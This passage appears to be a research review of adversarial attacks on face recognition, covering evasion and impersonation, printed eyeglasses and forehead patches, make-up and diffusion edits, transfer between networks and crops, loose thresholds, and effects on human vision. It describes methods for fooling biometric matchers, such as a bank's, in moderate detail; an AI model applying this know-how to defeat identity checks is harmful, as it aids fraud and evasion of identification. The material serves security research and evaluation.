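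Most of this perturbation is fine speckle, whose effect depends on exactly where the software samples it. Alignment samples the face at other positions and another scale, so many of the chosen signs no longer line up. This weakens an attack computed without accounting for alignment, but gives little protection against an attacker who allows for it. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in the optimisation, success on aligned faces rose from 24.4 to 74.6 percent.

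### Templates instead of labels

Much of the early work on adversarial perturbations attacked classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, such as "three" or "seven". The attacker raises the probability of a wrong label. Zhong and Deng (2020) explain in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* that face networks often learn from a similar task. During training, a final layer assigns each photograph to one of the people in the training collection. The finished matcher uses only the template computed just before that layer.

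A bank's customer is unlikely to be in the training data, so the network usually has no label for her that an attacker could target. But a template can be made from any photograph of her, and an attacker can target that instead. Zhong and Deng found that images made by attacking the template also worked better against other networks than images made by attacking the label. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, a 2020 survey, repeats that finding.

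An attacker who aims at the template of one photograph of the victim may fail because the matcher may hold a different one. Suppose two photographs of her score 0.60 with each other, and the attacker's picture scored 0.10 with both before he altered it. If he moves its template straight towards the first photograph's until the two score 0.395, his picture will score only about 0.27 with the second, and the matcher will reject it. He has to push the score with the first photograph higher or work with several photographs of her.

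Parlayıcı and colleagues note that researchers testing evasion usually compare the altered photograph with the original, while a deployed matcher would compare it with another picture of the same person.

### Why evasion is usually easier

Yang and colleagues say impersonation is generally harder than evasion, but the required changes in angle don't clearly show this. At a threshold of 70 degrees, an attacker whose photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the victim's has to move its template about 14 degrees towards hers. To evade a match with his own enrolled photograph, if it scores 0.60 with the new one, he has to move the new template about 17 degrees further away. An attacker with full knowledge of the matcher may find the two similarly difficult.

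An attacker who can't control the direction in which his template turns can still evade a match if he damages the picture enough, but he will almost never match a chosen victim. Suppose crude damage turns the template 56 degrees in a random direction. In hundreds of dimensions, that direction is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to both enrolled templates, so both scores shrink by the same factor. The score with his own enrolled photograph falls from 0.60 to just under the threshold, so he evades the match. The score with the victim's falls from 0.10 to about 0.06, which is further from a match than before.

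An image that impersonates a victim doesn't necessarily evade a match with the attacker either. A template moved 14 degrees towards the victim is still only 14 degrees from where it started, so the picture will usually still match the attacker. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) showed that successful impersonation doesn't guarantee evasion in black-box attacks.

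*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes a patch placed on a face image to impersonate a chosen person. The patch raised the average similarity to the target from 18 to 48 percent on the matcher FaceNet, while similarity to the person in the picture fell only from 75 to 69 percent. The impersonation succeeded in 27 percent of cases on FaceNet and 54 percent on another network.

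A lower threshold makes impersonation easier and evasion harder. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of the 13 methods in their survey used the same four threshold values, one for each of four research matchers. Papers had copied these values from one another since 2021. The values were supposed to give an FMR of 1 percent, but on whole photographs they gave between 2.3 and 5.4 percent, so impersonation looked more successful than it should have, and evasion looked less successful.

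### Eyeglasses and a printed patch

An attacker in front of a camera can't adjust every pixel of the captured image, but he can wear something that changes some of them. Sharif and colleagues showed this in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. According to *Amora* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019), the optimisation changed only the pixels on the frames, but could change those by a large amount.

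The toy example shows why the change has to be large. If the frames cover 6 percent of the picture, the attacker can change only about 2,260 values. Each would have to change by about 33 levels to raise the score by the same 0.295, and a pattern that strong is easy to see.

Zhong and Deng describe the glasses as the first gradient-based attack on deep face recognition and report that they achieved both impersonation and evasion in the physical world. Sharif and colleagues had full access to the networks, and Zhong and Deng put success rates with such access at almost 100 percent. Success rates vary greatly with the conditions. In its comparison with earlier work, the 2026 paper on the impersonation patch lists success rates of 9.1 percent for adversarial glasses and 4.7 percent for AdvHat, a printed paper sticker worn on a hat.

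A more recent wearable attack needs no gradient and uses only the matcher's score. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey rectangular forehead patch meant to stop a matcher from recognising the wearer. They built it from Gaussian blobs, soft-edged ovals that are strongest in the middle. In each round, a program tried 32 random blobs on top of the current pattern and kept the one that most reduced the matcher's score between two photographs of the same person. From time to time it restarted from a blank patch, saving the best pattern so far. The search took between 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons.

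On digital photographs from a standard collection, the finished patch made ArcFace, the matcher used in the search, reject 80.7 percent of same-person pairs. A plain grey rectangle made it reject 2.3 percent, and a patch showing another person's forehead 5.7 percent, so covering the forehead doesn't explain the result. FaceNet was much easier to disrupt. The patch showing another person's forehead made it reject 68.2 percent of pairs, even though nobody had optimised that patch against any network. This supports the idea that crude damage can be enough for evasion.

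The designers required the pattern to be symmetrical and grey. When they allowed colour, success against ArcFace fell to 70.1 percent, and without symmetry it fell to 65.4 percent. A less restricted search could have found the same pattern or a better one, but it had more possibilities to try. Trimming the pattern's lower edge, just above the eyebrows, removed almost all of the effect, while trimming the top made little difference.

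In the physical test, Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people wearing the printed patch as they walked towards a camera, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. They filmed each person for 60 seconds indoors and 60 seconds outdoors. They then added ten reference photographs of each person to two large collections of strangers' faces, and counted the video frames in which the matcher picked the wrong person. ArcFace did so in 63.4 and 66.6 percent of indoor frames and 65.5 and 71.6 percent of outdoor frames, depending on the collection. Although they also filmed outdoors, they mention only controlled indoor conditions when discussing limitations.

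These percentages are harder to interpret than the digital ones. The matcher was searching among many people, so a stranger may outscore a wearer who would still pass a one-to-one check. The results table also has no row for the same ten people with a bare forehead or a plain patch. If the matcher still identifies the wearer correctly in about a third of the frames, a system that examines many frames may well recognise him in at least one.

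### Make-up and generated edits

Other attacks don't limit how much each pixel can change, and try to keep the picture looking natural in some other way. AMT-GAN copies make-up from a reference photograph onto a face and adjusts the result to move the matcher's score in the desired direction. DiffAM does the same with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. *AuraMask* (2026) uses visible, deliberately stylized photo filters. All three use software to alter a photograph, so they don't require anyone to wear anything.

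*Adv-TGD*, by Ahmadieh and Karimian, uses a diffusion model to edit the face and optimises a small set of extra weights inside the generator rather than the pixels. The attack converts the source photograph into a compressed form, adds a fixed amount of noise, and has the generator remove it. It adjusts the extra weights until the restored face scores higher with the target. A mask confines the edit to the face. The objective rewards similarity to the target's template and penalises similarity to the source's, so the method combines impersonation with evasion.

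Another part uses a text description of features such as hairstyle, facial structure and accessories, which a separate model writes from the target's photograph. The edit may therefore carry over visible traits of the target along with the template, though Ahmadieh and Karimian give the text only a minor role. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.18 decibels corresponds to a root mean square change of about 10 levels over the whole picture, whereas two levels were enough in the toy example.

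Edits of this kind hold up better than speckle when the software samples the picture differently. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, the half-pixel shift that ruined the speckle lowered their success rates by only 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points. Resetting the thresholds to give an FMR of 1 percent on the images actually tested had a larger effect, cutting impersonation success from 30.2 to 14.1 percent for AMT-GAN and from 31.6 to 14.7 percent for DiffAM. The original DiffAM paper reports 75.79 percent, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could not fully explain why their own result was so much lower.

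Ahmadieh and Karimian report 85.9 percent on these same four matchers, so that figure may need a similar correction. They also report a lead of about 3 percentage points over one diffusion method and 6.25 over another. Those leads are hard to judge, because Parlayıcı and colleagues found two papers whose results for the same method, on the same photographs and at the same nominal thresholds, differed by up to 23.7 points on one matcher.

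### Amora, a "morphing" attack on one face

Amora, a method by Wang and colleagues, warps the image of one person's face so that the matcher no longer recognises that person. They call it an adversarial morphing attack, although it doesn't blend two people's faces as a passport morph does.

Wang and colleagues' method moves pixels instead of recolouring them. A *flow field* specifies how far each point of the picture shifts horizontally and vertically. To find useful fields, they generated pictures of 182 people smiling to slightly different degrees, recorded how the pixels moved between them, and kept the movements that misled a network. They then looked for statistical patterns linking a face to the movements that mislead the network about it. The method uses those patterns to construct a suitable field for a new photograph without access to the network's parameters.

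They first tested it on two networks that name a person from a fixed list. The success rate rose from 2 percent with the weakest deformations to 60 percent with the strongest against ResNet50, and from 34 to 61 percent against VGG16. The rate for VGG16 stayed at 34 percent across a range of deformations so slight that they can hardly have caused the mistakes, so the network may have made many of them on the original photographs too.

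A separate test used people who were not in the training data, which is closer to face verification. At a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 1,000, ResNet50 wrongly rejected 6.6 percent of same-person pairs before the attack and 35.5 percent with the strongest deformation. For VGG16, the rate rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent. A medium deformation that caused 8 percent of errors when ResNet50 chose from a list raised its false rejection rate by only half a percentage point.

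## Whether an attack made for one network fools another

An attacker who can't look inside a bank's matcher may compute an altered photograph on his own network and hope that it also works on the bank's. He then needs no contact with the bank's system until the photograph is ready. He could instead search by trial and error against the bank's system, as the designers of the forehead patch did with ArcFace, but commercial services limit how fast users can send requests. Kaznacheev and colleagues mention a free service that accepts 20 requests a minute. At that rate, the 20,000 comparisons in their longer searches would take almost 17 hours, and the operator might notice.

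### How researchers measure transfer

A transfer rate only makes sense if it names both networks. For impersonation, a researcher alters photographs on network A, then has network B compare each one with the victim's photograph:

transfer rate from A to B = altered photographs with s_B ≥ T_B, divided by all altered photographs

Here s_B is B's similarity score and T_B is B's threshold. For evasion, B compares the altered photograph with another picture of the same person, and the rate is the share of scores below T_B. A score of 0.3 may be common between strangers on one network and rare on another, so researchers give each network its own threshold, chosen to give the same false match rate (FMR).

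A full set of results fills a table, with source networks down the side and target networks across the top. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs on one source network, ResNet-50, and tried them on many others. These networks name what an image shows instead of comparing faces, so there is no FMR, and any wrong label counts as a success. No pixel value could change by more than 16 levels. Some of the success rates, in percent, were:

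| Method used on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a later method | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

ViT and Swin are transformers, which relate patches from different parts of the picture to one another. The other three are convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small filters. The first column shows the results of a white-box attack, which are a poor guide to the results in the other columns. The ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but it did worse than the one-step attack on every other network in the table. The extra steps apparently fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the others don't share.

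### How much two networks need to have in common

The toy matcher from the previous section gives a rough idea of how similar two networks have to be. It has 37,632 pixel values, each with a sensitivity of 0.001, and the attacker has to raise a score from 0.10 to 0.342. Suppose a second matcher has sensitivities of the same size, but some of them have the opposite sign. Wherever the signs agree, the attacker's change raises the second matcher's score, and wherever they differ, it lowers it. If the signs agree for a share p of the values, and each value changes by ε, then:

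change in the second score = (2p − 1) × 37,632 × 0.001 × ε

If each value changes by two levels, which was enough on the first matcher, the signs have to match for 91 percent of the values for the attack to transfer. With eight levels, just over 60 percent is enough. The signs would match for about half the values in two unrelated networks, so a strong perturbation can transfer even if the networks are only fairly weakly similar. A perturbation that barely works on the source network will usually fail on others.

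This raises the question of why separately trained networks would agree on more than half the signs at all.

### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the agreement to the training data. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the right answer, whether or not people can see that pattern.
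2. Some useful patterns are fragile, in that a small, well-chosen change makes them point to a wrong answer.
3. Any two networks are likely to learn similar fragile patterns.
4. A perturbation that reverses those patterns will therefore mislead both networks.

They define these terms for a task with two possible answers, where y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number:

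f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0

f is robustly useful if the average is still at least γ, for some γ > 0, after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but does not stay useful under attack. For example, if its average correlation with the correct label is 0.3 on ordinary images and −0.2 on attacked ones, it helps the network classify the ordinary images but misleads it on the attacked ones.

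To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took small photographs of animals and vehicles and altered each one slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label they had chosen. They then used that label for the photograph in the training set, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the wrong labels at random, so what a person could see in a picture was almost no help in predicting its label. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy, which it could only have learned to do from the alterations.

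The experiment is strong evidence that fragile patterns exist and are useful. The claim that different networks learn the same patterns has less support. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained several network designs on images rebuilt from one network's features, and all of them gave the same results, which suggests that the features aren't specific to one design.

Shared features can't explain every attack, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that other causes are possible. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features, and a network trained on them learns nothing that works on ordinary images.

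Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and concluded that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. If they are right, an attack should transfer best between networks trained in the same way, and similar data may not be enough for it to transfer. Many face matchers learn by assigning training photographs to people, so they may well share such shortcuts, but neither paper tested face matchers.

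### Nearby boundaries

A second explanation is geometric. Every network has a boundary between the images that get one answer and those that get another. For a matcher, the boundary is the set of images that score exactly at the threshold. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that successful perturbations fill large, connected regions rather than small, scattered pockets, and that these regions overlap between networks. For two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the perturbations that transferred formed a 25-dimensional space.

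The same paper measured how far apart different networks' boundaries are. In any direction from an ordinary image, the distance to a network's boundary was on average larger than the gap between the two networks' boundaries. If A's boundary is 10 units away in one direction and B's is 11, a perturbation of 10.5 units in that direction fools only A, while one of 12 units fools both. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the boundaries are this close together even when the networks have been trained to resist attacks.

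The closeness of two networks' decision boundaries explains how an attack can transfer between them, but not why the boundaries are close. Shared features could be the reason, so the two explanations are compatible. The measurements are also averages, so they don't show whether a particular picture will transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) notes that most work on boundaries covers a single network and that few studies examine how the boundaries of different networks relate.

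*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also measures distances within a network. It ranks perpendicular directions by the size of the change needed to reach the boundary, smallest first. That change becomes visible at about the 20th direction for a network trained to resist attacks, and beyond the 50th for an ordinary one. A faint perturbation can therefore fool the network in only a limited number of these directions, and some of them may not work on another network.

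Another, bolder hypothesis in the 2017 paper is that attacks transfer between any two networks that are accurate and easy to attack. The results for ResNet-50 count against it. Attacks made for ResNet-50 in ten small steps fooled it 99.6 percent of the time but fooled the transformer ViT only 7.5 percent of the time, and ordinary transformers aren't known for resisting direct attacks. All the networks sorted the same kinds of images, so a common task doesn't guarantee transfer between different designs.

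### What raises transfer

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, compare attacking a network to training one. A network trained on too few pictures learns their accidental details, and a perturbation computed on too few networks similarly fits the accidental details of those networks. Computing the perturbation on more varied networks should therefore help it fool others, just as training on more varied pictures should help a network handle new ones.

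The most direct way to get it is to use several surrogate models at once. The attacker raises the average of their scores, so a change that only one of them responds to gains him little. Ahmadieh and Karimian refine this in *Adv-TGD*. For surrogate k, with score s_k, threshold T_k and a small safety margin Δ, the penalty is:

penalty_k = T_k + Δ − s_k if this is positive, and otherwise 0

With a threshold of 0.30 and a margin of 0.05, a surrogate that scores 0.20 adds 0.15 to the total, while one that scores 0.40 adds nothing. The attack therefore concentrates on surrogates that still reject the picture. The margin pushes the picture a little past each boundary, which should help if another network's boundary lies slightly further out.

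The attacker's program can also add variety by randomly resizing, shifting, cropping or blurring the altered photograph at each step before it calculates the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the photograph, so it can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

Zhou and colleagues vary the surrogate's parameters instead. An existing method of this kind continues to train a finished network and saves several versions along the way. This is hard to do with face matchers, because developers often publish a matcher without the final layer they used to train it. Zhou and colleagues attach a new layer with random parameters and train the network further. They also train a second copy in which all the parameters start random. They use versions saved at intervals during both runs as surrogates. The second run adds variety, because versions that all come from one finished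 network tend to resemble one another.

They also make each surrogate harder to fool by adding small changes to its internal features that work against the attack, so the perturbation has to be strong enough to overcome those changes. They report that the complete method outperforms earlier attacks.

Such claims need some caution. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers under identical conditions, and some failed to beat older baselines, which suggests that the original comparisons were unfair.

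### The same network with a different crop

Even if the attacker has an exact copy of the target network, the attack may fail because the system crops faces differently. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated this effect by using ArcFace both to compute the attacks and to test them. They changed only the face detector, which determines the crop, or the resizing method. They used 3,000 portraits of 300 celebrities for evasion attacks, and set a separate threshold for each version of the system, at an FMR of 5 percent.

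The table shows success rates in percent for one of their three attacks, LowKey, with four of the seven detectors.

| Detector used to compute the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses Centerface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 94 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 83 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 100 |

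The attack always succeeded when the detectors matched, but its success rate fell to 22 percent with the worst mismatch. Croft and colleagues found that the network relies on different parts of the face when the crop changes. Attacks tended to lose more strength when the two crops overlapped less, but the link was weak.

The success rates in the table also depend on the direction of transfer. An attack computed with OpenCV crops succeeded 97 percent of the time on Dlib crops, but only 23 percent in the other direction. This may partly reflect how well ArcFace works with each crop. After the MTCNN attack, photographs of the same person scored higher on Dlib crops than on OpenCV crops, yet more of them fell below the threshold on Dlib crops. The Dlib threshold must therefore have been higher, probably because photographs of different people also score higher on those crops. Some genuine pairs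 may fall below it even without an attack, but the results don't include a rejection rate for unaltered photographs.

The resizing method made little difference, with one exception. An attack called MIM failed almost completely when its designer's copy of the system used nearest-neighbour resizing and the real system used any other method. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each small block. Presumably the attack altered only those pixels, and the other methods weakened the changes by averaging them with unaltered neighbours. These results are consistent with the large effect of a half-pixel shift described earlier, because that test moved the sampling points, while Croft and colleagues changed how the software blends pixels.

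A perturbation can even change how the detector crops the photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran the same detector again on the altered photographs, it drew a slightly different box, which overlapped the original by about 93 percent. For LowKey, the average similarity to the original photograph rose from −0.58 to −0.30, so the attack became less effective even though it was made for that detector and network.

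An attacker can prepare for unknown preprocessing by computing the perturbation over several crops and resizing methods. This raised LowKey's success from 66 to 90 percent when the attack used MTCNN as its main detector and the system used OpenCV. Doing so weakened the attack on MTCNN crops, but not enough to lower the success rate there.

Croft and colleagues expect a change of crop to weaken fainter noise more. It is unclear how faint their own noise was, because they state limits of 8 and 12 levels per pixel value but report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which would mean a typical change of 60 levels.

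### From ArcFace to FaceNet with a forehead patch

Kaznacheev and colleagues designed their patch of Gaussian blobs using only ArcFace's scores, but it fooled two other networks more often than it fooled ArcFace. On one standard collection of photographs, it made ArcFace reject 80.7 percent of same-person pairs, FaceNet 86.4 percent, and SphereFace 98.9 percent. On a second collection, ArcFace rejected 69.0 percent and FaceNet 86.9 percent.

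A higher rejection rate on the target than on the source suggests that the target is easy to disrupt. Even the unoptimised patch showing a stranger's forehead made FaceNet reject most pairs. The optimised pattern raised FaceNet's rejection rate by only about 18 percentage points more in the first collection and 23 in the second. It raised SphereFace's rate by 41 points over the unoptimised patch, which is better evidence of transfer.

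Kaznacheev and colleagues' tests of alternative designs support the same conclusion. On FaceNet, the colour version succeeded in 58.2 percent of cases, the version without symmetry in 68.5 percent, and the version made without restarting the search in 68.7 percent. Only the final design clearly beat the stranger's forehead, which succeeded in 68.2 percent. They don't give the FMR of their thresholds, and a strict threshold would make an evasion attack look more successful.

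### Impersonation on four research networks

Three impersonation attacks from 2026 were tested in almost the same way. Two of them, *Adv-TGD* and *DiffAttack*, are by Ahmadieh and Karimian. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the third, *Flux-Guard*, as privacy protection. It edits a portrait according to a written request, such as adding glasses or lipstick, and in the last stages of generation moves the face's template towards a chosen person's.

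All three use the same four research matchers, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. The attack uses three of them as surrogates and is tested on the fourth, which is named in the column heading below. The figures are success rates in percent on a set of celebrity portraits, at a nominal FMR of 1 in 100. PGD is ordinary pixel noise, computed with the iterated gradient method.

| Photographs | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
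| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, Adv-TGD and DiffAttack tests | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Adv-TGD | 90.6 | 94.8 | 63.4 | 96.2 |
| DiffAttack | 89.5 | 93.7 | 62.6 | 95.0 |
| Unaltered, Flux-Guard test | 4.5 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 23.1 |
| PGD, Flux-Guard test | 20.6 | 36.8 | 1.9 | 43.9 |
| Flux-Guard | 85.4 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 99.5 |

These rates are high for attacks on a network that wasn't used in the optimisation. But the two papers by Ahmadieh and Karimian shouldn't count as independent evidence. *DiffAttack* reports eight success rates across two photo collections and four networks, and each is 0.988 times the corresponding rate in *Adv-TGD*. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce the same ratio eight times. Some rates in *DiffAttack*, such as 87.72 percent, also can't come from a single run on 1,000 pairs, because each pair changes the rate by 0.1 percentage points. Averaging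 several runs could explain the extra decimals, but not the constant ratio.

### How loose the thresholds are

The *Flux-Guard* paper reports thresholds of 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.302 for MobileFace and 0.409 for FaceNet. On IR152, two templates can be up to 80 degrees apart and still count as a match. An FMR of 1 in 100 is ten thousand times looser than the 1 in a million used in NIST's border scenarios. At roughly that stricter setting, the older attack that Kim and colleagues reran almost always failed, while their own often succeeded. The papers on Adv-TGD, DiffAttack and Flux-Guard report no success rates at a stricter threshold, so they don't show whether these attacks would often succeed there or almost always fail.

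The rows for unaltered photographs show that the real FMR was often even higher. At an FMR of 1 in 100, about 1 percent of unaltered photographs should match the victim, but MobileFace accepted 13.6 percent in one test and 23.1 percent in the other. One likely cause is thresholds copied from earlier papers, which Parlayıcı and colleagues found to be too low for the images in use. Another is the small number of victims. Ahmadieh and Karimian used 1,000 source photographs per collection but only five victims, and Wang and colleagues used four. With so few, a single victim who resembles many of the source faces on a given network raises the rate for the whole test.

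Excluding accidental matches barely changes the best results but lowers those of weak attacks much more. Flux-Guard's 99.5 percent on MobileFace includes 23.1 percent of pairs that would probably have matched anyway, but the attack still succeeded on about 99 percent of the rest. Pixel noise on MobileFace drops from 43.9 percent of all pairs to about 27 percent of those that didn't match at first. On FaceNet, 1.85 percent of pairs matched with pixel noise and 1.60 percent without any attack, so the noise hardly transferred.

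### Few networks, few victims

All three methods had their lowest success rate against FaceNet, about 63 percent, compared with 85 to nearly 100 percent against the other networks. IR152 and IRSE50 belong to the same family of designs, so an attack on either has a similar network among its surrogates. FaceNet, from 2015, has no similar network in the group. Its rate is probably the better guide to how an attack would do against an unfamiliar network, though it comes from only one old network. On a second, smaller set of photographs, Flux-Guard's rate against FaceNet was 49.3 percent.

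Results for the same attack vary between these papers, as they did for the methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues compared. TIP-IM, an older noise attack, fooled MobileFace in 48.1 percent of cases according to *Adv-TGD* and 79.0 percent according to *Flux-Guard*. On FaceNet, *Adv-TGD* reports the higher rate, 37.9 percent compared with 11.5 percent in *Flux-Guard*. Both papers use portraits from the same celebrity collection, but with separately chosen samples and victims.

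Ahmadieh and Karimian also appear to have used the same photograph of each victim to compute the attack and to test it. Their results therefore show that the attack transfers to another network, but not whether it transfers to another photograph of the victim.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues searched for each altered portrait among about 500 faces, including another photograph of the person in the portrait. This test was more demanding in one respect, because the victim had to outscore the real person as well as everybody else to rank first. The victim did so for 58.5 percent of the Flux-Guard images on average, and for 26.3 percent on FaceNet. Passing the threshold is thus much easier than replacing the original identity.

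### Commercial services

Both research groups also tried their images on commercial services, but neither reports a success rate. Ahmadieh and Karimian sent 100 pairs from each of two photo collections to Face++, a face-comparison service that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues report average confidence scores from Face++ and a second service, Aliyun. Each group's new method scored higher than its rivals.

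A high average score doesn't show how many pictures would be accepted. Suppose a bank accepts scores of 80 and above. If ten pictures each score 75, the bank rejects all of them. If five score 95 and five score 55, the average is still 75, but the bank accepts half. Calculating a success rate requires an acceptance score, fixed in advance and tied to a known false match rate, and the scores of the same pairs before the attack.

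Judging by the example pictures in *DiffAttack*, the gap between methods may be smaller on a commercial service than on research networks. On the commercial service, one TIP-IM image received a confidence score of 75.7, and two DiffAttack images received 76.1 and 76.6. On the research networks, the average success rates were about 50 percent for TIP-IM and 85 percent for DiffAttack. The commercial scores are weak evidence because they come from three pictures selected for the paper.

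### What one successful picture shows

An altered photograph that fools ArcFace may not fool a particular bank's system. In the experiments by Croft and colleagues, the chance that such a picture fooled ArcFace again ranged from 22 to 100 percent, depending only on which software cropped the face. The bank may also use a different network, trained on private data and set to a stricter threshold. The face studies described here don't separate the effect of the training data from that of the network's design, so nobody can precisely estimate how much these differences would matter.

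An attack that fails on one network may still work on another. The forehead patch, for example, worked more often on FaceNet than on the network its designers had used. A picture that clears the thresholds of several unrelated networks by a wide margin is a more serious threat than one that barely passes on a single network. An evaluator who knows the bank's training data, preprocessing and threshold could build a close copy of its matcher and test fairly reliably whether the picture would fool it. Without that knowledge, she would have to try the picture on the bank's own system.

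## Whether adversarial perturbations affect human vision

A perturbation computed on one network can fool another because the two respond to some of the same patterns in an image. A human viewer can be thought of as one more system to which an attack might transfer, though one whose inner workings no attacker can read. The argument that it will transfer has three steps:

1. Perturbations that fool many different networks do so by changing features that those networks share.
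2. Human vision relies on some of the same features.
3. Such perturbations should therefore push people's judgements towards the attacker's chosen answer too.

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support the first step, although the networks may share shortcuts because they are trained in similar ways. The second step is less certain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point to some hints in its favour. When researchers altered an image of a cat so that networks would label it a computer from many angles, the cat developed computer-like features, and a sticker designed to make networks report a toaster looks rather like a toaster. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a test in which people saw only the magnified perturbations. They named the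 object in the original photograph far more often than chance would predict, but the attack was meant to hide that object and make networks report a different one.

Even if both premises are true, we can't infer from them how large the effect on people should be, because an attack may mostly use features that networks share with each other but not with us. Suppose the signs of a second system's sensitivities matched the toy matcher's for 52 percent of the values. An attack that changed each value by eight levels would then raise the second system's score by only about 0.05, short of the 0.242 the attacker needed.

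### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues designed their images to be as likely as possible to fool people as well as networks. They computed each perturbation on ten networks together. Each image first passed through a layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture more towards its edges, based on measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The perturbation therefore couldn't depend on detail too fine for a person to see. Pixel values could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is visible.

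The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each. They then had a little over two seconds to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The short exposure makes people err even on clean pictures, so a small influence is detectable. It also gives the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lack, little time to act.

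Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people made more mistakes on altered pictures simply because noise makes a picture harder to see. For comparison, they showed photographs to which they had added the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped version changed the answers of two networks held back for testing in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, while the normal version succeeded against them in 57 to 89 percent. People also made more mistakes with the normal version. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with it than with the flipped one.

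Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect. Their first experiment has the same design and the same number of participants in each group, so it apparently uses the same data. The normal perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down one.

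The upside-down control isn't perfect, because a perturbation that follows an animal's outlines may hide them better than one that doesn't. Another condition addresses this by making both available answers wrong, so that merely hiding the object would favour neither. For example, participants saw an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to the networks, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They still chose the attacker's answer significantly more than half the time in all three groups, although only their quicker responses showed a significant bias.

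Elsayed and colleagues say their perturbations generally don't change the answer a person gives with unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people were wrong on 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the controls. The researchers accept that hidden detail may explain some of the difference.

### Guessing what the machine saw

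*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested people on images made without regard for human vision. Some were abstract patterns that a network labelled as objects with high confidence, and others were altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional models. In most of the eight experiments, participants were told that a machine had named each image and were asked to guess the machine's answer. The paper reported that, each time, more than 80 percent of participants agreed with the machine more often than guessing would predict.

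Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people agreed with the machine. The table leaves out a variant of the 48-label test in which people named each image themselves. Its result was almost the same.

| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
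| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
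| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When there were 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the machine on two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have met that threshold.

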